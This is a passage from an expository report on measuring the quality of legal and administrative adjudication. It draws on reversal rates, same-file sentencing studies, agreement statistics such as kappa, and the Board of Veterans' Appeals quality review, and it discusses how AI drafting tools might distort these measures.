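Standards of review also change over time. Huang (2011) notes in *Lightened Scrutiny* that the Second Circuit long gave full review to mixed questions, which concern how a legal rule applies to a set of facts. It still listed that standard in 2001, but by 2005 it had begun to choose between full and deferential review in civil cases, depending on the question. After that change, a trial judge could expect fewer reversals even if their work stayed the same.

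How much the standard of review matters is difficult to measure. *Deference Realities* (2026) uses language models to classify about 500,000 published federal cases and study how rules on deference to government agencies affect who wins. It warns that simple inferences from agencies' win rates can be wrong for many reasons. The parties' reactions alone could hide an effect. If courts start to defer more, people with weak cases may stop suing, and the agency may then win no more often than before because its remaining opponents have better cases.

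### Changes in the law and years of delay

An appeal may succeed because the law changed after the decision. In July 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *MM* on the support that some disability claimants need to engage with other people. The ruling changed how the department assesses Personal Independence Payment, and officials reviewed old claims. The final report on that review, *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), appeared almost seven years after the judgment. An examiner who had faithfully followed the guidance in 2015 could turn out to have been wrong. An evaluator who counted that against the examiner would be penalizing them for failing to predict the ruling.

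Slow appeals give the law more time to change and leave recent figures incomplete. The benefit appeals that British tribunals closed in April to June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, and the immigration appeals had taken 65. Tribunals have so far overturned about 3% of initial disability decisions made since 2021, but only 2% of those made in 2024–25. The department cautions that the figures for later periods could rise as more appeals finish.

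Suppose an agency introduced an AI tool in 2025 and compared that year's reversal rate with the rate for 2022. The 2025 rate could be lower even if the agency's decisions were no better, because many of the 2025 appeals would still be pending. By the time those appeals were decided, the agency might have replaced the tool with a newer version.

Reversals are also so rare that detecting a change in their rate requires a large study. An evaluator would need about 5,300 decisions made with the tool and 5,300 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% of decisions reversed, at the usual level of statistical significance. All of those decisions would have to be followed until the time for appeals had run out.

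### The reviewers' own leanings

Reversal rates depend partly on which judges hear the appeals. Cohen and Dehejia studied how reversals in the American federal courts relate to the party of the president who nominated each judge. At baseline, 39% of appeals ended in reversal. Since 2000, replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one has raised the reversal rate for trial judges nominated by Republicans by about 9 percentage points. The increase for trial judges nominated by Democrats was about a third smaller.

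Norway's courts assign criminal appeals to panels at random, and some panels reverse more readily than others. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, used those differences to study how reversals affect trial judges. Judges whose sentences a panel reversed changed how likely they were to impose prison afterwards. A reversal that depended partly on which panel heard the appeal can therefore affect defendants in later, unrelated cases.

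### When the appeals court is overloaded

Huang examined whether busy appeals courts overturn fewer decisions. Judges had suspected this for decades, but long-run trends could not show whether they were right, because the mix of cases changes as caseloads grow. A shock in 2002 gave him a better test. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US attorney general ordered the immigration appeals board to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The board sped up its work, and many of the people it ruled against appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit and to the Ninth, which covers the western states. Caseloads in these two circuits rose by more than 40%, while other circuits were barely affected.

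Huang looked only at civil appeals from the ordinary trial courts, such as contract and employment disputes, which went to the same judges as the immigration cases. Before the surge, about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth ended in at least a partial reversal or a remand. Three years into the surge, it had lowered both rates by about four percentage points. Rates in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

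The drop persisted when he separately excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals. The number of civil appeals showed no abrupt change that would suggest a different mix of cases. An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit also fits the explanation. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its 13 seats became vacant and reversals fell. Reversals rebounded when new judges filled four of the seats in late 1998.

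A decision in Washington about deportation cases thus made trial judges in New York and California look better on this measure. Readers of the opinions would not have noticed the change, because the courts kept citing the same standards of review. Huang calls such unannounced differences between circuits "silent splits".

Huang's data don't identify individual judges or show how the change came about. Affirming a decision can take less time than explaining a reversal, and a busy court may rely more on rules that bar arguments a lawyer failed to raise at trial. Huang also considers the possibility that a court with too little time to study a case is right to trust the trial judge, because forcing it to intervene more often could introduce errors.

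### Adding judges

If overload lowers reversal rates, adding judges should raise them. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) tests for this effect in more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts, dated 1970 to 2024. It compares the share of appeals in the database that ended in reversal before and after legislatures created new judgeships.

The estimated effect of each added judge on the reversal rate is 0.50 percentage points in the paper's text (95% confidence interval −0.31 to +1.31), but 0.3 points in its results table. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and the interval is consistent with no effect or a substantial one. At the upper end, six new judges would raise the reversal rate by almost eight points, from a base of about 27%.

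Howell has good reason to blame the data. Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once. The software that sorted opinions into reversals and affirmances classified about 14% of a sample of 100 differently from a human reader. Seven courts' records contained only published opinions, while two-thirds of Virginia's opinions were unpublished or had no clear status. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, so a state's apparent reversal rate depends partly on which opinions the database includes.

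Howell then repeated Huang's analysis. The drop in reversals reappeared in the official court statistics that Huang had used, but not in the database of opinions. Because the database did not show an effect this large in the federal courts, where its coverage is better, it provides little evidence about whether a smaller effect exists in the states. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because a new judge may be more inclined to reverse than the judges already on the court.

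### Larger panels

The number of judges who hear an appeal also affects the reversal rate. Halberstam (2015), in *Trial and Error*, studied American state supreme courts, which have five, seven or nine members. Courts with five members reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. Those with seven reversed three to four percentage points more, and those with nine reversed another nine to ten points more.

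States differ in many other ways, so Halberstam also compared cases within the same court, which is sometimes short of members because a judge has died or left. Each additional judge who took part was associated with about two more reversals per 100 cases.

Halberstam argues that the larger panels make worse decisions. Let q be the share of reviewed decisions that the law requires the court to uphold, and p the probability that the panel rules correctly. The panel reverses by mistake in q(1 − p) of cases and correctly in (1 − q)p, so its reversal rate is

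r = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

The courts reverse fewer than half of the decisions they review. If they are also right more often than not, then q, the share of those decisions that were correct, must be greater than one half. In that case, the reversal rate r rises as the courts' accuracy p falls, because the additional good decisions they overturn outnumber the additional bad ones they leave in place.

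Suppose 80 of 100 appealed decisions are correct. A panel that is right 95% of the time overturns 4 correct decisions and 19 wrong ones, a total of 23. A panel that is right 85% of the time overturns 12 correct decisions and 17 wrong ones, a total of 29. About two-fifths of the second panel's reversals are mistakes.

The argument assumes that a panel is as likely to err by reversing as by upholding. Howell hypothesizes instead that judges short of time uphold decisions by default and miss errors that a closer look would reveal, in which case more reversals would be a sign of better review. A rise in the reversal rate can therefore mean that review has improved or deteriorated, and the count of reversals alone doesn't show which. Halberstam's result also depends on larger courts not choosing more reversal-prone cases, although the comparison within courts makes that less of a worry.

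### Obedience and correctness

A sceptic may object that reversals measure only obedience to the higher court. A lower judge who predicts the higher court's views well will have few reversals, whether or not those views are right. The objection is strongest where the higher court chooses its cases. *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* observes that such courts reverse in order to make broader policy statements, so a reversal may reflect the court's plans for the law more than the quality of the decision below.

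The usual reply is that obeying higher courts is part of deciding correctly. A trial judge must apply the law as higher courts have stated it, and one who ignores a binding precedent has made a legal error even if the precedent is foolish. Litigants also need a final decision, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the US Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final.

The legal philosopher Hart distinguished the finality of a ruling from its correctness. He compared a final court to the scorer in a game, whose ruling settles the score. Players can still recognise a wrong ruling, because the scorer is supposed to apply a rule.

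The case for treating a reversal as a sign of error is strongest for clear questions of law on which the higher court has already ruled. It is weaker for findings of fact, since the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeal judges usually did not. It is weaker still when two panels of the same court would decide the appeal differently, because the trial judge cannot follow both and will be judged right or wrong depending on which panel hears the case.

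### What AI could change

AI assistance might lower reversal rates without making decisions more accurate. This is conjecture, but the mechanism is plausible. A drafting tool can state the correct standard, discuss every factor in the statute and answer each of the losing party's arguments. An appeal court that looks for missing reasons will then find fewer gaps. But the tool could have written equally complete reasons for the opposite result, so a thorough draft is poor evidence that the judge chose the right result.

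Research on judges working without AI suggests that they adapt to the risk of reversal. Halberstam cites a 2012 study by Choi, Gulati and Posner in which federal trial judges facing less predictable appeal panels published fewer but higher-quality opinions. In another formal model, Hübert shows how biased trial judges can use their control over procedure to get the outcomes they want while their rulings move closer to the higher court's doctrine. A tool that lets judges produce polished reasons with little effort could make this easier.

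AI could also raise reversal rates. Huang's findings suggest that appeal judges may overturn more decisions if AI helps them get through long records faster, though the judges may not spend the time saved on closer scrutiny.

Cheaper drafting may also increase the number of appeals. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI has reached the courts, but mostly concerns new lawsuits:

- In California, Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two counties, leaving out debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).
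- British employment claims rose 39% in a year, and judges warned that AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.
- Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented litigants to judges in 2025–26, up from 477. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

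Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that in an October ruling, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned about AI filings in appeals. One judge's warning does not establish how many extra appeals AI has produced.

British tribunals received 46,000 benefit appeals in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, but chatbots may not explain the increase. The benefits department had completed 42% more reconsiderations in the quarter to April than a year before, and claimants can appeal once that step is over. The share of new disability claims that succeeded also fell from 43% to 37%, so the department had either become stricter or received weaker claims. Both changes would produce more appeals even if no claimants used chatbots. Immigration appeals fell by 21% over the same period, although those appellants had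 access to the same tools.

If AI does make appeals cheaper, the ratios will change even where the decisions stay the same. Suppose Office A starts using AI assistance in the same year that its claimants start using free chatbots, and appeals rise from 100 to 300 and reversals from 30 to 60. Even if the examiners' work has not changed, the office can cite a fall in reversals per appeal from 30% to 20%, while its critics can cite a rise in reversals per decision from 3% to 6%.

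A comparison within one office would avoid much of this. If the office randomly selects which claims examiners decide with AI assistance, both groups of claimants have the same access to chatbots and face the same law, reviewers and delays. If the claimants whose decisions AI helped to write appeal less often or lose more of their appeals, the decisions may be better, or the reasons may only be more persuasive.

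## Agreement studies: several judges decide the same case

An institution can measure disagreement directly by having several adjudicators decide the same file independently, then comparing their answers. Grant rates set only upper and lower limits on disagreement, and appeals cover only the decisions that someone chose to contest. A same-file study covers whatever cases the researchers pick and measures how often the adjudicators agree, which is called inter-rater agreement. Like grant rates, it does not show which adjudicator was right.

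### The Second Circuit sentencing study

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same offenders on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) analysed the results for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts. Over six weeks, each judge received up to 30 presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the offender. The judges responded to 1,442 of the 1,465 reports sent, roughly as much sentencing as they normally did in half a year.

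The first 20 reports came from real files, with names and dates changed. Chief probation officers chose them, under instructions to avoid cases that would strike a judge as unusual. No judge received a case that he had already sentenced. These five cases give an idea of the range:

| Type of offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
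| Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax | 3 years, $5,000 fine | 1 year, $5,000 fine | 3 months, $5,000 fine |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months, then unsupervised probation | Suspended if the defendant left the country |
| Stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

These gaps came from broad disagreement, not from a few eccentric judges. In the extortion case, 12 judges imposed 15 years or more and another 12 imposed eight years or less. Parole would have narrowed the difference, since the offender could have applied for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest. But parole would not have reduced disagreement over whether to imprison an offender or order probation. The judges split on that question in 16 of the 20 cases and all chose prison in the other four.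 Without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they still split in 12.

Partridge and Eldridge then checked whether some judges were simply tougher than others. For 13 of the cases, they ranked the judges from 1 (most severe) to 50 (least severe). The average ranks of 29 of the 50 judges were within three places of the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient. A comparison of average sentences would have missed most of the disagreement.

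Marvin Frankel, a judge who helped to organise the experiment, was a leading critic of judges' freedom in sentencing, and in 1984 Congress ordered binding guidelines to restrict it. Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than as a percentage because sentences had grown longer. The guidelines probably also reduced disagreement about individual cases, because the top of each permitted range was only 25% above the bottom, but the estimate compares only averages, so it does not show by how much.

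### Sentencing councils

Some courts already had several judges consider the same real offender. In Brooklyn, the sentencing judge reached a preliminary decision, had to discuss the case with two colleagues, and then decided alone. If the members of such a sentencing council write down their proposed sentences before they meet, the court can compare their judgments of the same file in a real case. *Sentencing Councils* (1975) used the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn to estimate the extent of sentencing disparity there.

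Councils were supposed to reduce disparity as well as reveal it. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) tested whether they reduced it, using court records from the 1950s and 1960s. It compared how widely sentences for similar offenders varied before and after three courts introduced councils, and used Philadelphia, which had none, as a rough check on national trends. The table counts the combinations of offence and sentence type in which disparity changed.

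| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The Center's researchers had not expected any increases. Their explanation is that Chicago's judges cared about reaching consensus, while Brooklyn's went through many cases quickly, with other judges waiting in line, and did not mind disagreeing. Hearing colleagues' views without having to reconcile them may have made the Brooklyn judges more aware of their differences. With three courts, this is only a reasonable guess. The 1974 experiment offers some support, because Brooklyn's ten judges had all taken part in councils for at least two years, and the sentences they chose alone in the extortion case still ranged from five to 15 years.

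### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is easy to misread. Two judges who grant nearly every claim will usually agree, even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges with the same grant rates would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two judges agree on 82 of 100 claims, and each grants 90. By chance, both would grant 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both would refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the judges still agree on 82 claims but each grants only 50, expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

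The two scores differ so much because the judges in the 90% court mostly refuse different people. Each refuses ten, with only one in common, while in the 50% court each refuses 50, with 41 in common. The same problem affects grants in a court that refuses nearly everyone, as the American immigration courts did in 2026.

Kappa does not distinguish between judges who set different thresholds and judges who rank the cases differently. Suppose one judge grants 80% of claims and another 20%, and the lenient judge grants every claim the strict one does. They agree perfectly about which claims are stronger but reach different decisions on 60% of claims, so kappa is only (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.12. The two judges in the 50% court have a much higher kappa, although their disagreements have nothing to do with leniency. An institution needs to know which problem it has, because a clearer threshold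 would help the first pair but do little for the second.

Cohen's kappa also works only for two raters who both decide every case, and in its basic form it treats any mismatch as total. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more raters, when some ratings are missing, or when answers lie on a scale. All three were true of the Second Circuit study, where between 39 and 49 usable sentences came back for each of the 20 cases. The formula is

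alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

When decisions are lengths of time, alpha usually measures disagreement as the average squared difference. Say two judges give one offender two years and four years, and another offender eight and ten. The squared difference within each case is 4. The average across all six pairings of the four sentences is 26.7, so alpha is 1 − 4/26.7 = 0.85. Basic kappa would be 0, because the judges never chose the same number.

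Measuring how much judges disagree requires deciding how far apart two answers are, which is contentious for criminal sentences. Partridge and Eldridge thought most people would call six months in prison harsher than a $5,000 fine, but they saw no meaningful way to say how much harsher. They ranked the sentences and reported no single coefficient. The Federal Judicial Center also refused to put prison and probation on one scale, because people would have disputed any set of weights.

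### Restaurant kitchens and insurance premiums

Agreement studies usually give judges the same paper file, but food-safety inspectors can visit the same kitchen. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial that Daniel Ho of Stanford ran with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. Half of the inspection staff, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly assigned colleague. The two inspectors scored the premises separately, then compared notes and discussed why they differed.

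*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that two inspectors on the same visit cited different major items of the health code in 60% of visits. This happened even when they agreed about the risks to food. Much of the disagreement therefore came from translating an observation into a code item, and the department wrote guidance for the items that caused the most confusion.

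The trial then tested whether the exercise changed the inspectors' ordinary work. Across more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone, peer review raised the number of violations they detected by 17% to 19%. It also appeared to make inspectors more consistent with one another, though substantial differences remained. The increase in violations suggests that inspectors noticed more and did not merely settle on a common habit. But nobody had a correct list of violations for each kitchen, so some of the extra citations may have been wrong.

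Companies run similar exercises called "noise audits", a term from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same thing. In an audit of an insurer, underwriters priced identical policies, and the auditors divided the difference between two underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. The median difference was 55%, which is the difference between premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters it was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

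In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman puts the gap between underwriters at 50% and concludes that they were "absolutely wasting their time". That conclusion is too strong, because if policies range in price from $1,000 to $100,000, underwriters who differ by half on each one can still tell cheap risks from expensive ones. Alpha would reflect this, since it compares disagreement within cases with the differences between them, but a percentage gap would not. The same caution applies to a study of criminal sentences cited in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, in which two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years and the average sentence was seven years.

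Kahneman also found that the same person's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. If each adjudicator sees a file only once, researchers can't tell a lasting difference between two adjudicators from a temporary change in one of them. To separate the two, they need to give some adjudicators the same case again, disguised, after they have forgotten it.

Audits also need cooperation. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations prefer not to examine noise because it makes people look bad. The Second Circuit judges took part under a promise that nobody would publish their individual sentences.

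### Separating leniency from consistency

Same-file studies take up adjudicators' time, but the Canadian refugee appeals described earlier suggest a way to get some of the same information from ordinary records. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris assumes that each appeal has a certain strength, which judges perceive imperfectly. A judge approves an appeal if its perceived strength exceeds her threshold. A lower threshold means she is more lenient, and more random error in her perception means she is less consistent. Approval rates alone aren't enough to separate leniency from inconsistency, so Norris also uses the results of the full hearings.

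Two first-round judges might each approve 20 of 100 comparable appeals. If 12 of the 20 that one judge approved succeed, but only 7 of the other's do, the judge with 7 successes has probably let in weaker cases.

Norris could also assess the judges who hold the full hearings, although no third round checks their decisions. Appeals that survive a strict first-round judge are stronger on average than those that survive a lenient one. A hearing judge who recognises strong cases will therefore approve a much larger share of the strict judge's appeals than of the lenient judge's. If she approves both groups at nearly the same rate, she is not detecting the difference.

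The 2017 draft estimates how much inconsistency harms appellants. If everyone had received a full hearing, about 19% of the original refusals would have been overturned, compared with 6% under the two-stage system. Refugee lawyers surveyed by Norris tended to give better ratings to judges who were more consistent according to the model, which is useful outside evidence for the model's estimates.

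Norris found that judges' consistency improved most in their first year on the court and more slowly for at least ten years. Partridge and Eldridge found no more consensus among experienced judges than among newer ones. The two results can be partly reconciled, because some of the newer judges in the 1974 Partridge and Eldridge study had been on the bench for almost three years and had already passed the period of fastest learning. Norris also found that judges in their first five years became less consistent when their workload was high, while experienced judges did not. An institution that raises its throughput should therefore check the consistency of its newest adjudicators first.

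The method's weak point is its assumption that all judges are trying to measure the same quality. In the 1974 experiment, the judges' positions relative to one another changed from case to case, and Partridge and Eldridge thought each judge might have had a rational explanation. A judge with an unusual but defensible view of what makes a claim strong would appear inconsistent in Norris's model, because colleagues at the full hearing would reject more of her choices. Norris found signs that errors of perception explain more of the disagreement than ideological differences do, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

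### Paper files and legitimate discretion

Critics of same-file studies object that deciding a case on paper differs from judging a person. The judges in the 1974 study heard no lawyers and never saw the defendants. They also knew that nobody would go to prison, and a few carelessly imposed sentences the law did not allow.

Partridge and Eldridge answered that meeting a defendant might change individual sentences without bringing them closer together. A likeable defendant might get less time from every judge, or might charm some judges and irritate others. They took more seriously the objection that the sentences had no real consequences, since a judge may find it easier to be harsh when no family will suffer. To test this, they looked only at eight cases involving familiar offences and at the 32 judges appointed before 1969, who could draw on years of real sentences. The spread was about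 the same, and in the extortion case it still ran from three years to 20. They also pointed out that the experiment had removed one source of disparity, because in real life different probation officers would write different reports about the same offender.

These replies are good for sentencing after a guilty plea, where judges rely heavily on a written report. They are weaker for a trial that depends on which witness to believe, where good advocacy might make judges agree more or less. Many benefits claims are decided from the written file, so a paper study reproduces the real task closely.

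The other common objection is that lawmakers sometimes intend adjudicators to differ. If a statute allows anything from probation to 20 years, two judges can choose different sentences within that range without either making an error. The usual reply is that like cases should be treated alike. Anderson and colleagues quote Robert Jackson, who as attorney general in 1940 called it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a sentence to depend on the judge.

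Both positions can be right, and the history of the guidelines shows how hard they are to balance. Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official, pressed in 1987 for rules that would leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and wrote that experience had persuaded him "the cure is worse than the disease". An institution can use an agreement study to measure how much its decisions depend on luck, but not to determine how much of that luck it ought to remove. Disagreement is most worrying on questions that have one answer, such as whether a claimant earned enough last year to qualify.

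### When adjudicators share an AI tool

All of these studies depend on adjudicators reaching their answers independently, but adjudicators who share an AI tool and repeat its mistakes are not independent.

Suppose two judges decide yes-or-no cases, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68%. If both instead follow a tool that is right 75% of the time, they agree in every case, but each is right less often.

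| How the two judges decide | They agree | Each is right |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 68% | 80% |
| Both follow a 75%-accurate tool in a random half of cases | 84% | 77.5% |
| Both follow a 75%-accurate tool in every case | 100% | 75% |
| Both follow a 90%-accurate tool in every case | 100% | 90% |

Kappa does not solve the problem, because it corrects only for agreement that arises by chance, and these judges agree because they follow the same tool. If half of the claims deserve to succeed and the judges err equally in both directions, kappa rises from 0.36 when they decide separately to 1 when they follow either tool. Real judges' errors are not fully independent even without AI, since some files confuse most readers, so the increase would usually be smaller than in the table. It would be just as hard to tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

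Norris's method has the same vulnerability. If both judges in a two-stage system read the same tool's summary, the second will tend to approve what the first approved, and the first will look more consistent than she is.

Advice does not always make judges' decisions more alike. In two further cases in the Second Circuit experiment, a random half of the judges received a sentence recommendation attributed to a fictitious chief probation officer. The recommendation was probation and a fine in one case and three years in prison in the other. Judges who saw the recommendation chose that sentence somewhat more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few judges, the statistical test could generally detect only gaps of around 40 percentage points or more, so it would have missed a moderate effect. Judges may also give more weight to a detailed AI draft than to one line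 from a stranger.

To measure how an AI tool affects agreement, an institution can give the same files to two random groups of adjudicators and supply the tool's advice to only one group. This works better than comparing agreement before and after the tool arrives. If agreement is higher in the group with the advice, by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the increase. To find out whether the extra agreement is an improvement, the institution needs to plant a fault in some of the files, such as a summary that omits a decisive medical report. If the adjudicators with the tool agree with one another but most of them miss the report, they have become more consistent and less accurate.

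Shared advice can also hide disagreements that an institution could learn from. The Seattle inspectors' differences showed their managers which parts of the health code needed explaining, and a tool that filled in the same code item for everyone would have hidden their confusion. Adjudicators can preserve this information by recording a provisional decision before they see the tool's output. The institution can then measure agreement before and after the advice and see which decisions the tool changed.

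## Internal audits: reviewers check a sample of decisions

In a quality review, an institution's own staff choose which decisions to check, so the sample can include decisions that nobody appealed. The institution can then estimate the error rate across all its decisions. But the estimate depends on what the reviewers count as an error, and an institution that reviews its own work has a reason to choose a lenient definition.

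### How a quality review works

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, described the main ways to select decisions for review in its Recommendation 2021-10, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). An agency with few cases can review all of them. An agency with more cases can draw a random sample, though reviewers will then spend much of their time on decisions with nothing wrong. It can also over-sample the types of cases where it expects problems, or select only cases with particular features, but it may then miss problems elsewhere.

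The choice of sample affects the measured error rate. Suppose an agency decides 9,000 simple claims with errors in 2% of them and 1,000 complex claims with errors in 20%. It makes 380 errors, a rate of 3.8%. If reviewers read 200 claims of each kind, they will find about 44 errors in 400 files, or 11%. To estimate the true rate, the agency has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the caseload.

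Agencies also differ in who reviews decisions. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray studied these programmes for ACUS and summarised their findings in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). A large agency can employ full-time reviewers, while in some agencies adjudicators comment on one another's drafts. Reviewers need enough expertise for adjudicators to respect their comments and enough independence to make unwelcome ones.

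The reviewers then need to define error. They can ask whether a higher body would overturn the decision, or whether the reasoning follows the law and the agency's policies. ACUS advises agencies to consider both, and warns against relying on appeal results alone because appealed cases may not be typical.

If the review happens before the decision goes out, the judge can still fix a mistake. But a reviewer who presses a judge to change a draft may interfere with the judge's independence. Reviewing decisions after they go out avoids that problem, but by then some people will have received faulty ones.

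Finally, the agency must decide who sees the results. ACUS recommends that agencies give adjudicators individual feedback, including praise, and report recurring problems to the staff who write rules and run training. It also recommends that agencies publish the standards their reviewers apply.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute a decision by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), mostly about disability compensation. Staff attorneys draft the decisions and judges sign them. A veteran who loses can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

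In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back. The programme randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for a team of full-time attorneys to read. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out.

Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, because the drafts the team read differed only by chance from the rest. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the memos had improved the decisions, veterans should have appealed the reviewed ones less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. The programme had no appreciable effect on either outcome, and the large number of cases made the estimates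 precise.

Ho and Marcus report that veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision that reviewers had judged free of error as one that nobody had reviewed (*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research).

The experiment measured the effect of reviewing a particular draft. If the prospect of review made judges more careful with every case, or if training based on the reviewers' findings helped everyone, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not have shown it. Such benefits are possible, but they would not explain why the memos had so little effect.

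The low error rate is part of the explanation. For more than a decade the Board reported accuracy of between 91% and 95%, so its reviewers found errors in fewer than one draft in ten. Correcting all of those drafts could have changed the outcome of only a small share of the reviewed cases.

### Why accuracy conflicted with correction

The accuracy rate was the share of reviewed drafts in which the team found no error, so each memo that helped a judge fix a draft also lowered the Board's published score. A stricter team would have corrected more decisions but lowered the score further. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy measure conflicted with correcting errors.

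The reviewers were lenient by the court's standard. They found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions, according to SIEPR. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

VA's general counsel questioned the department's accuracy figures in 2010 because the court was sending back so many cases, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). David Ames, a former chief of the review office and a co-author of the study, said that talented attorneys had spent their time on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

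In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the memos had no effect, since it comes from interviews and documents, and Ames had designed an alternative programme while at the Board. The leniency also has a less cynical possible explanation. Board officials say reviewers must respect judges' discretion, and a team that takes this seriously will overlook many faults that an appeals court would not.

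### How 94% accuracy can coexist with frequent remands

In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the 52,661 it decided the year before. The increase followed a rise in the quotas for the attorneys who draft decisions. The Board reported 94% accuracy for the year.

Unless the review would have detected a decline in quality, the stable accuracy rate doesn't show that the Board gained speed without losing quality. Reviewers looking for unmistakable errors might have passed just as many drafts even if attorneys had begun to skim the medical records and shorten their explanations.

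In fiscal years 2019 to 2022, by contrast, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, a 2026 article from a firm that represents veterans, reports that the share is still about 80%.

The mix of cases could account for much of the gap. Reviewers sample every kind of decision, including those that grant veterans' claims, while the court sees only the decisions veterans choose to appeal. Veterans appealed 7.4% of cases in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (2024). If the court sends back 80% of those appeals, it sends back about 6% of all Board decisions. That would be consistent with an accuracy rate of 94% if veterans appealed every faulty decision and the court caught them all.

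When the reviewers and the court read the same decisions, the court sent back most of those the reviewers had passed. If the reviewers had been applying the court's standard, the court should have upheld most of these decisions, whichever ones veterans appealed. The mix of cases therefore cannot explain the disagreement, and the two bodies must have been applying different standards.

The definition of an error can greatly change the reported accuracy rate. Suppose the court would find the reasoning defective in 36 of 100 decisions, but reviewers flag only six. They will report an accuracy rate of 94%. Nobody knows whether the court would fault that many of the Board's decisions, because it never sees most of them.

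Even the court's own records can support very different scores. The transcript of a November 2023 hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), contains three figures for fiscal year 2022:

| Share of decisions upheld | Who used it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | The Board's chairman | Decisions that judges affirmed, compared only with those they reversed outright |
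| About 27% | A law firm for veterans | 411 affirmed, compared with about 1,120 that judges at least partly set aside |
| 5% | The subcommittee's chairman | Denials that were legally correct, out of those appealed |

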